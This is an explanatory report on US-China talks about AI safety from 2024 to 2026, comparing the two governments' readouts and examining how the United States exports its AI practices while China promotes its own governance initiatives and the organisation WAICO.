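# Obstacles to US-China cooperation on AI safety: competing standards, values and the export of American "best practices"

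## What have the United States and China agreed on AI safety so far?

The United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, have agreed on less about AI safety than the news after each summit suggested. Their governments have talked about the dangers of AI from time to time since 2024. In 2026 the talks were given a name, a date for the next round and a plan for a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. Over the same period, Washington has said that it will set its own best practices for AI (recommended ways of building, testing and releasing it that need not be required by law) and spread them to the world, while Beijing promotes its own rules and institutions. Some observers think that this export of national rules makes a safety agreement harder to reach.

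AI safety means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The two governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chinese official texts often use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a phrase translated as "AI safety risks" may also cover matters that an American official would classify as cybersecurity or national security.

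"Cooperation" can also mean several things. In "track one" meetings, officials speak for their governments and can commit them, though often they only exchange positions. In "track two" talks, academics, former officials and company researchers meet without that authority, so they can discuss ideas that no minister could raise. In joint technical work, specialists from both countries might run the same test on the same model and compare results, or agree on a common format for reporting accidents. A binding agreement puts obligations in writing and usually gives each party a way to verify that the other is complying. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The United States and China have no agreement of this kind on AI. Their public record consists of official talks, statements of principle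 and promises of more talks.

Much of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries each government writes of its own meetings. A statement that appears in both governments' readouts is good evidence of an agreement. A statement in only one is weaker evidence, and an official's recollection on television is weaker still.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following an understanding that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had reached in San Francisco the previous November. The Americans afterwards called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans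 complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected strongly to American pressure on their AI industry, particularly export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad.

A popular explanation for the failure, that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who wanted the chip controls lifted, is fairly accurate about the Chinese delegation but less so about the American one. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the agencies that usually handle technical negotiations on AI, including the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Two policy bodies, the White House National Security Council and the State Department, jointly led the American side and brought senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. These officials may have known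 the subject well, but sending them is different from sending the engineers who test models.

The two governments differed more clearly in what they wanted from the meeting. Geopolitechs compares the Chinese approach to earlier climate talks, in which the technical subject also served as a pillar of the wider relationship. The Americans saw the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk. An American official who came to discuss dangerous uses of AI would therefore hear a complaint about chips as a change of subject, while a Chinese diplomat responsible for the whole relationship would consider chips central to the talks.

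Even so, the mismatch better explains why the first meeting had little substance than why such a long gap followed, since both sides had said they wanted to continue. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many people expected his administration to revive the talks, but it showed little enthusiasm, and the two governments' dealings over AI came to centre on chips and computing power.

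Before that, Biden and Xi had produced one result. At their last meeting while both were in office, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides saw a need "to maintain human control over decisions" about using nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed in formal political language that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The statement is fairly precise about the weapon, the decision and who must make it. But it does not cover conventional weapons or the release of a dangerous commercial model, and it gives neither country a way to inspect the other's nuclear command system.

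### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

The present round of talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed in television interviews that the subject had come up.

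Their descriptions did not closely match Guo's. Guo spoke of the two countries jointly promoting the development and governance of AI for the benefit of humanity. Bessent, in remarks reproduced by Geopolitechs, spoke of a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. Trump was more doubtful. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but added a moment later that he did want some. From the start, China presented the dialogue as shared governance of AI, while the United States presented it as something closer to a pact between two leading powers against outsiders.

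Little followed in public over the summer. When a reporter in Beijing asked on 7 September about coming talks on AI, the official answer was only that the two sides were in communication, as 李 (2026) noted in the headline of *中美将举行人工智能对话*. The first exchange took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during Vice-Premier He Lifeng's economic and trade consultations with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI exchange in one sentence at the end, without listing topics or participants. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent had concentrated that weekend on creating the incident channel.

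A foreign ministry and a national security staff ran the 2024 talks in Geneva, while the treasury secretary and the vice-premier in charge of the trade negotiations ran those in 2026. The change helps because both men see their presidents' priorities at first hand and meet often. But safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, so either side can easily trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

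Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September during a state visit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against one another, that they could continue the AI dialogue, and that they should jointly prevent misuse and preserve human control of the technology. The same account says Trump replied that AI affects the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. In his own public remarks at the time, Trump was less enthusiastic, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

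### The two texts of 26 September

The White House posted its summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese government published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are so similar that the two governments must have worked from common wording.

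| | White House | Chinese government (English version) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
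| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The difference in the name is smaller than it looks, because "SI" in the Trump administration's documents simply means AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement. The American title therefore does not limit the talks to "superintelligence" in the usual sense of a future system far more capable than any human being.

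The two governments' accounts of the meeting differ on the name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the same. The Chinese government then used the old term throughout its own text, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference has no practical effect, but it is a checkable case of Washington announcing an agreement that Beijing's published wording does not support, which is worth remembering when the claimed agreement concerns weapons.

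The dates also differ slightly. "By November" would allow, or arguably require, an October meeting, while "in November" fixes the month. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they counted the New York conversation as the first and apparently no longer count the Geneva talks. China's Commerce Ministry explicitly called the New York conversation the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to a state-television headline of 24 September that appears beside 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account.

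These few sentences are the most reliable part of the record, since both governments published them with the same substance. They commit the two countries to talk again and to set up a line of communication. They don't require either country to test a model before release or to hold back a dangerous one, and they don't define an "incident". Berkowitz noted at once that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough to justify using the line, or what each government would have to tell the other.

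The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This promise came from the same visit as the incident channel but is separate from it, and concerns military crises of any cause. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Chinese statement ran to one page and gave few details. The same report found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the calmer relationship outlast the leaders' personal warmth.

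### Two agendas for November

Both sides then indicated what they wanted from the next exchange. 玉渊谭天 spoke to people close to the subject in both countries, including a central participant in the track-two talks and someone involved in the Chinese negotiating effort. The latter said that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary proposes first defining what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, then setting rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report. It also calls for China to participate more fully in discussions of AI and for more countries to be heard. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator and one of the Americans interviewed, thought that federal cooperation might move slowly and that California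 could go first.

Bessent set out American expectations for the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

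Both lists cover incidents, and grading risks is somewhat similar to testing for them. But an exchange of practices would let each country keep its own, while a shared scale of risk would require both to classify the same event in the same way. The Chinese list is more demanding, at least as written, but less official, because it comes from a state-media commentary, which can propose terms that no Chinese negotiator has put forward.

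### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent, who had travelled with the president, told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

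If that is right, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how far, because Bessent described it in more than one way. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing a target and an air-defence system firing at an incoming missile within seconds. But he went on to say that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under this narrower wording, many smaller uses of force would not be covered. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024. An officer who approves a computer's list of two hundred targets all at once is involved, but few people would say that the officer controls each strike.

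The Chinese readout does not confirm Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account, but it concerns AI in general and does not mention armed forces. Xi was also saying what the two countries should do, and he had said much the same in Washington two months earlier, so his statement can hardly count as a new pledge. By contrast, the readout states explicitly that in Shenzhen the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for the relationship as a whole.

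The longer Chinese-language dispatch, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention a military agreement either. Unlike the English version, it reports that Trump proposed closer cooperation in agricultural products, energy and "super intelligence". It uses Trump's preferred term when reporting his remarks and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's.

Bessent's account may still be true. Readouts are selective, as the missing line in the English version shows. In May, only Beijing announced the dialogue, and the White House did not put it in writing until four months later. A government may also have reasons to keep a military understanding out of a public text. But commanders in either country cannot follow an understanding that one party has described aloud and the other has not published. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according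 to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Until a text appears, the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons remains the firmer commitment, although it is two years older and much narrower.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The public evidence does not settle whether the talks took place. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and reported that public statements did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Neither the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue.

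The two governments may have treated the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) went further, referring in its summary to a "Shenzhen dialogue" on superintelligence. He Lifeng, who had led the Chinese side in New York, was in the room with Xi, and Bessent made the trip with Trump. But if a few minutes between the presidents counted as the November round, the definitions and reporting rules on the Chinese list probably got little attention. It is equally possible that officials met separately without announcing it, or that the date slipped. It is also unclear who attended, if anyone did.

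Trump and Xi will next meet in Miami in mid-December, during the summit of the G20 group of large economies at Trump's golf club in Doral. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent listed the Miami meeting as the fourth and last of the year's summits between the two presidents. According to AsiaOne's report, the meeting is expected to deal with the final tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction and the fate of the trade truce, which the presidents extended by only two months in September. The report lists no AI item for Miami.

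## How does the United States turn its own practices into international ones?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American approach in a pre-recorded CNBC interview on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. According to a Reuters report by Lawder, Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values "on this" and "roll those out to the world".

When Bessent gave the interview, Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, had exposed major security flaws in software, and banks were hurrying to repair their networks. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt financial markets. Bessent's remedy was the proposed protocol with China. In a longer extract from the interview, published in the blog post *Bessent* (2026), he described the protocol too as a way to go forward with "best practices for AI". He therefore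 used "best practices" in the same interview for both what Washington would work out with Beijing and what Washington would supply itself and spread everywhere.

It isn't obvious what Bessent meant by "this" and "those". Lawder took him to mean the AI models, in which case Washington would spread its practices by selling products that already follow them. AFP's *Bessent to CNBC* took the remark more broadly, as a statement about how Washington would set the course for AI, which sounds more like rules for other governments to adopt. Washington is trying to do both, and the difference matters because a foreign hospital can buy an American product without its government accepting an American rule.

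### The plan of July 2025

The policy predates the interview. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan. In its last part, on diplomacy and security, the administration proposed exporting the whole American AI "stack" to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. The stack is everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips and models to applications, and the plan includes standards in it. The administration justified the exports partly as a defensive measure, arguing that countries that could not buy from the United States would buy from its rivals.

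In the same part of the plan, the administration instructed American diplomats in international organisations to argue for rules that leave room for innovation and reflect American values, and to resist Chinese influence over technical standards. It complained that bodies such as the United Nations had produced too many burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. It also wanted allies to match American export controls, and government experts to test frontier models for national security risks.

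One of the practices the United States promotes is restraint in regulating AI. Apart from testing, the plan treats international AI rules more as a danger to American companies than as something the world needs. A government that adopted the American approach in full would be agreeing to do some safety work, but also to leave much of AI unregulated.

### Guidance from CAISI and NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal office closest to the technical side of AI safety. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and rewrote its mission. CAISI develops guidance, makes voluntary agreements with AI companies, and tests models for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon. It also assesses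 foreign models, including Chinese ones.

Lutnick also told CAISI to protect American companies from foreign regulation that Washington considers unnecessary and to help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Governments can properly promote their own industries, but a foreign official who receives a CAISI testing method has to consider that the office that wrote it is also charged with promoting American business.

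CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for the risks of its AI systems, identify and measure those risks, and decide how to respond. It is voluntary, but such guidance can gain force when a large customer writes it into a contract or a legislature rewards its use. In 2025, for example, Texas passed an AI law that offers a legal defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance.

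The United States can also spread its practices through international standards bodies, though more slowly. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI, for which the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. Experts propose texts, and national delegations vote on them. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should normally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Text from a NIST document can therefore end up, years later, in the product rules of a country that never negotiated with the United States. China also has a vote on this committee, unlike in the other American efforts described here.

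### What a buyer would get

The American AI Exports Program is the most concrete attempt to carry out the plan. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department invited companies to submit proposals between 1 April and 30 June 2026. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce said it hoped the world's next AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values". Bessent's interview came six weeks after this announcement, so he was not improvising.

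Companies apply as a consortium that can supply every layer of an AI system. If the Commerce Department approves, or "designates", a package, American officials add it to a menu they show to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the conditions.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a system to help rural clinics read chest X-rays, and an American consortium offers it a designated package. Several of the package's conditions refer to a "country of concern", a category in American law that includes China.

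| Layer | In the ministry's package | Main American condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers and cloud services | Normally at least 51 per cent US content by value; the consortium must disclose suppliers from a country of concern |
| Data | Preparing and labelling X-ray images | No provider from a country of concern |
| Model | The system that interprets the images | Owner normally at least 51 per cent American; no model from a country of concern |
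| Security | Protection of patient records and the model | No provider from a country of concern; security measures in line with American or comparable standards |
| Application | The program on the clinic's screen | No provider from a country of concern |

The ministry would first notice these rules when choosing partners. Most governments want a local company to install and maintain such a system. If the ministry's usual contractor were majority-owned by a Chinese firm, the consortium could not use it, even as a subcontractor. The ban is based on ownership and location, so even a perfect security record would not exempt the contractor.

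The choice of model would also be limited. Some Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These can be attractive to a poor health service because it can run them on its own machines and adapt them to local needs. Commerce will not designate a package that contains one of these Chinese models, but it allows open-weight models from elsewhere as long as a qualifying American company handles their deployment and support. Under an exception for what Commerce calls "National Champion Enterprises", a Kenyan developer could supply the model for a package sold in Kenya, but not in Uganda, if the department found this to be in the American national interest.

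American technical standards enter most directly through security requirements. The consortium must name the cybersecurity standards it will meet, and the Commerce Department mentions two NIST documents, the Cybersecurity Framework and a catalogue of baseline controls for information systems. Clinics in Kenya might then control passwords and keep access records as NIST recommends to American agencies. Even for security, the department accepts "comparable frameworks" suited to the buyer's market.

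Export law reaches furthest because it can still apply after the sale. Whether the chips need a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination and the user. A licence may restrict who can use them and for what, and moving them to another country later may require new US permission. Designation gives a package priority in the licensing queue but guarantees neither approval nor a loan, though Commerce can refer the buyer to federal lenders. *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, adds that support may also come through an interagency group on economic diplomacy.

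These conditions bind the consortium, but they bind the ministry only to the extent that the contract and the export licence impose them. The call for proposals doesn't forbid the ministry from running a Chinese model on other computers. The ministry could also buy only some of the package's five layers, although a consortium has to offer all of them.

The call for proposals contains little about AI safety. Commerce considers national security and "risk-mitigation" when it judges a package, but it does not require CAISI to have tested the model. It also sets no limit on dangerous abilities and does not require anyone to report accidents. If the model began to miss tuberculosis in children, the ministry would have to rely on its contract, Kenyan law and any promises the developer had made. The package would bring American security standards and rules about who may own the supplier. It would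 bring the practices for handling dangerous models, which Bessent's interview was about, only if the company happened to follow them.

China is also part of the sales strategy. The U.S. Department of Commerce regards a proposal as stronger when the customer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A proposal to sell to Kenya, for example, would be stronger if a Chinese company were also bidding. In an earlier announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt tied America's lead in AI to its ability to sell to allies. Beijing is unlikely to see the programme as a contribution to shared safety, and Commerce doesn't present it as one.

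Chip licensing also complicates the dialogue with China. On the day of Bessent's interview, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent told CNBC that he knew nothing about the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. The official in charge of the AI talks therefore does not control the licences that the Chinese delegation complained about in Geneva.

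### Pacts with allies

The State Department tries to influence governments, while Commerce focuses on customers. In December 2025, State launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other things AI depends on. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the founding declaration, which refers to Trump's call for alliances that "promote the adoption of trusted technology". In practice, "trusted" describes the supplier at least as much as the product.

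Pax Silica has since expanded into AI policy. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which favours pro-growth policies over restrictions. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported that Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands had joined and that more than twenty countries now supported the partnership.

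On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the declaration, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes at length, the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software and know-how whose theft could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience.

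The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". That baseline concerns protecting valuable assets from hostile actors. A model that is perfectly secure against theft can still be dangerous to release, and the signatories did not set out how to decide whether a model is dangerous in this way.

The declaration does not bind its signatories very tightly. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that they have no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding system of joint export limits. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a related declaration that same week. But some EU members, though friendly to Washington, worried that its rules were too broad and could reduce Europe's freedom to regulate technology for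 itself.

Funding is another weak point. The State Department planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the small American outlet Bureaucracy Times, could not establish how much of it Congress had provided or the department had spent. The same article describes the "Silicon Highway", a proposed system that would use AI to check cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in American support. The State Department named no preferred technical standard for connecting it to other systems and left applicants to propose one. If the project goes ahead and spreads, other ports could have to match a standard that a contractor chose and no government negotiated.

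The declaration does not name China, but Beijing took it as aimed at China. On 16 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. Diplomacy continued, and Xi met Trump as planned three days after the spokesperson's remarks. It is hard to tell whether the declaration made Chinese officials less willing to accept a specific safety measure, because none had been proposed.

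### What are the best practices?

A foreign government that wanted to adopt American best practices for AI safety would have some trouble finding them. In May, Bessent said he was "very satisfied" with how the leading companies had released their models so far, which suggests that the best practices he had in mind were largely what the companies already do.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks. Each framework describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the protections it will add if a model has them. These documents contain serious technical work, some of which is probably the best available. But the companies set their thresholds separately, mostly judge their own results and can rewrite the documents when they like.

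Government testing adds an outside check, with the companies' permission. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release. Under such agreements, government specialists can find problems and report them to the company, but they cannot block a release. In the May interview, Bessent said the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their coming models and called them "very good partners".

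Binding rules come mainly from the states. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days, but within twenty-four hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, which applies from January 2027 and generally requires developers to report incidents within seventy-two hours. Neither state requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model.

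In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Congress has passed no general law requiring safety tests before a frontier model is released. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. The order can't cancel state laws by itself, but it leaves foreign officials unsure how long those laws will last.

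All this weakens the American offer in practice. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, and Chinese commentary has called for reporting deadlines. An American negotiator who wanted to propose the domestic rule would have to choose between California's fifteen days and New York's seventy-two hours, or admit that there is no general federal deadline. Asking Beijing to require tests before release would be even more awkward, because Washington does not require them of American companies.

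It also makes the offer look temporary. A country that had copied the American approach in 2024 would have built its system around mandatory reports to the government, and the United States would have dropped that approach a few months later. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. All governments change their policies, but it is hard to persuade other countries to adopt "US values" if the guidance that expresses them depends on who won the last election.

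The European Union exports its rules by passing laws that foreign companies follow because they want access to the European market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The United States has stronger AI companies but no comparable law for frontier safety, so it has to rely on those companies' products and on persuasion. This can still work, because a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities in California usually sells the same model in Kenya, and Kenyan customers get some benefit from the test even if no government requires it.

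### The case for rules from the leader

A defender of the American approach would probably first argue that it is fast. When Mythos revealed how exposed many networks were, the Treasury worked with the eleven largest American banks to repair them and planned to do the same with smaller banks, without first having to negotiate a treaty. The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024 and their next in September 2026. The most capable models changed several times in between, so a text that took two years to negotiate might have described abilities that no longer mattered.

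The other half of the argument is that the companies building the most capable models usually meet new dangers first, so their engineers are well placed to say which tests work. Negotiators from many countries need wording that all of them can accept, including countries with no frontier developers and those that want to slow the leader down. A weak rule that everyone signs may protect people less than a good one that spreads through products and contracts. And if Washington waited for agreement, customers would go on buying AI, perhaps from companies that test less.

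The history of encryption gives this argument some support. In 1997 NIST, a US government agency, set out to replace an ageing American encryption standard. It invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs and try to break one another's in public, and in 2000 it chose a cipher by two Belgians. The resulting Advanced Encryption Standard took about four years to produce and now protects banking and web traffic in most countries, without a treaty requiring its use.

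Foreigners accepted NIST's encryption standard largely because they had helped to write and test it, so its adoption was not simply an export of American practices. But NIST's reputation suffered after reports that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST recommended. NIST withdrew the recommendation in 2014. Despite the success of NIST's cipher, the Chinese authorities promote their own, SM4, for commercial use. The two can coexist because banks can support both. Separate American and Chinese limits on dangerous AI models would work less well, because a group shut out by one country's rules could turn to a model from the other.

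The argument from leadership is therefore strongest for allies and customers, who want American products and have some reason to trust the seller, and much weaker for China. American companies, Kenya and Japan can all adopt excellent practices without changing what a Chinese developer releases. If the aim is to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, as Bessent said in May, Chinese developers have to be part of the arrangement, and Washington has no means of rolling out its practices to them.

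### From "roll out" to "exchange"

By November Bessent had changed his wording, saying in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to "exchange" best practices. The word implies that China also has practices worth hearing about. He also spoke of a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to Newsroom America's summary of the text released by the Treasury.

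One can read this as a change of policy. In May there was only a plan to talk. By November the presidents had met again, both governments had published matching descriptions of an AI dialogue, and Bessent had led the first exchange in New York. Someone who has to ask Chinese officials for their cooperation has good reason to stop talking about rolling out American values. The November speech should also be the better guide to policy, because it was a prepared text, which officials normally check more carefully than an answer in an interview.

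The other reading is that Bessent adapted his words to his listeners. CNBC's viewers are mostly interested in business and markets, while the National Committee, at whose gala he spoke, promotes engagement with China. In June, between the two appearances, he had sounded more combative. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported that he also threatened retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains". He had already mentioned the idea of best practices with China before November, in the same interview in which he used the phrase about American values.

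The second reading fits the evidence better. Five days after the speech, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with its nine partners, and Beijing contributed nothing to its terms. In the speech itself, Bessent said that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their approaches would not always converge, The Straits Times reported. He could exchange information on testing with Chinese officials and still promote American packages to everyone else without contradicting himself.

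The change of verb may still matter, because an official who has publicly promised an exchange will find it harder to arrive with a finished American document and no questions. The first real evidence that it matters would be a testing method that one country changed after seeing the other's. Neither government has announced one.

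## What does China promote instead, and where do the two programmes meet?

China had its own programme for AI abroad long before Bessent talked about rolling out American practices. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing summit on the Belt and Road, China's scheme for building ports, railways and networks in other countries. The initiative is a short, non-binding statement of principles, but Chinese officials have repeated its wording ever since.

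Some of the principles would fit easily into a Western document. China called for AI that always stays under human control, for testing according to the level of risk, and for the protection of personal data. It also said that anyone supplying AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. Other principles were more obviously aimed at the United States. China opposed forming exclusive groups to keep other countries from developing AI, and opposed disrupting supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for American sanctions and export controls. Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before Xi spoke.

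The Chinese government issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. The full text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by saying that AI can be "an international public good". Most of its thirteen points concern development, such as data centres, power supply, open-source software and training for poorer countries. One point covers safety, including risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. Under another, national standards bodies would work through the existing international ones.

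A foreign official may well find the Chinese plan friendlier than the White House's, which is titled *Winning the Race*. This is partly because the White House was instructing federal agencies, while China was writing for other governments. When China instructed its own agencies in its 2017 AI development plan, it set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

### What 29 countries signed in Shanghai

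At the same 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi took the idea to the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. The following June, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) that Beijing was inviting all countries to join.

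On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO. Asia Times (2026) wrote that China had forged AI partnerships with 28 nations at the July 2026 conference, but this was one treaty rather than 28 separate deals. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The conference also produced two documents separate from the treaty, an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026).

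Eight more countries signed the treaty on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, printed the full list of 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The list has sixteen members in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa are among them. No EU member state or signatory of the San Francisco Declaration is on the list.

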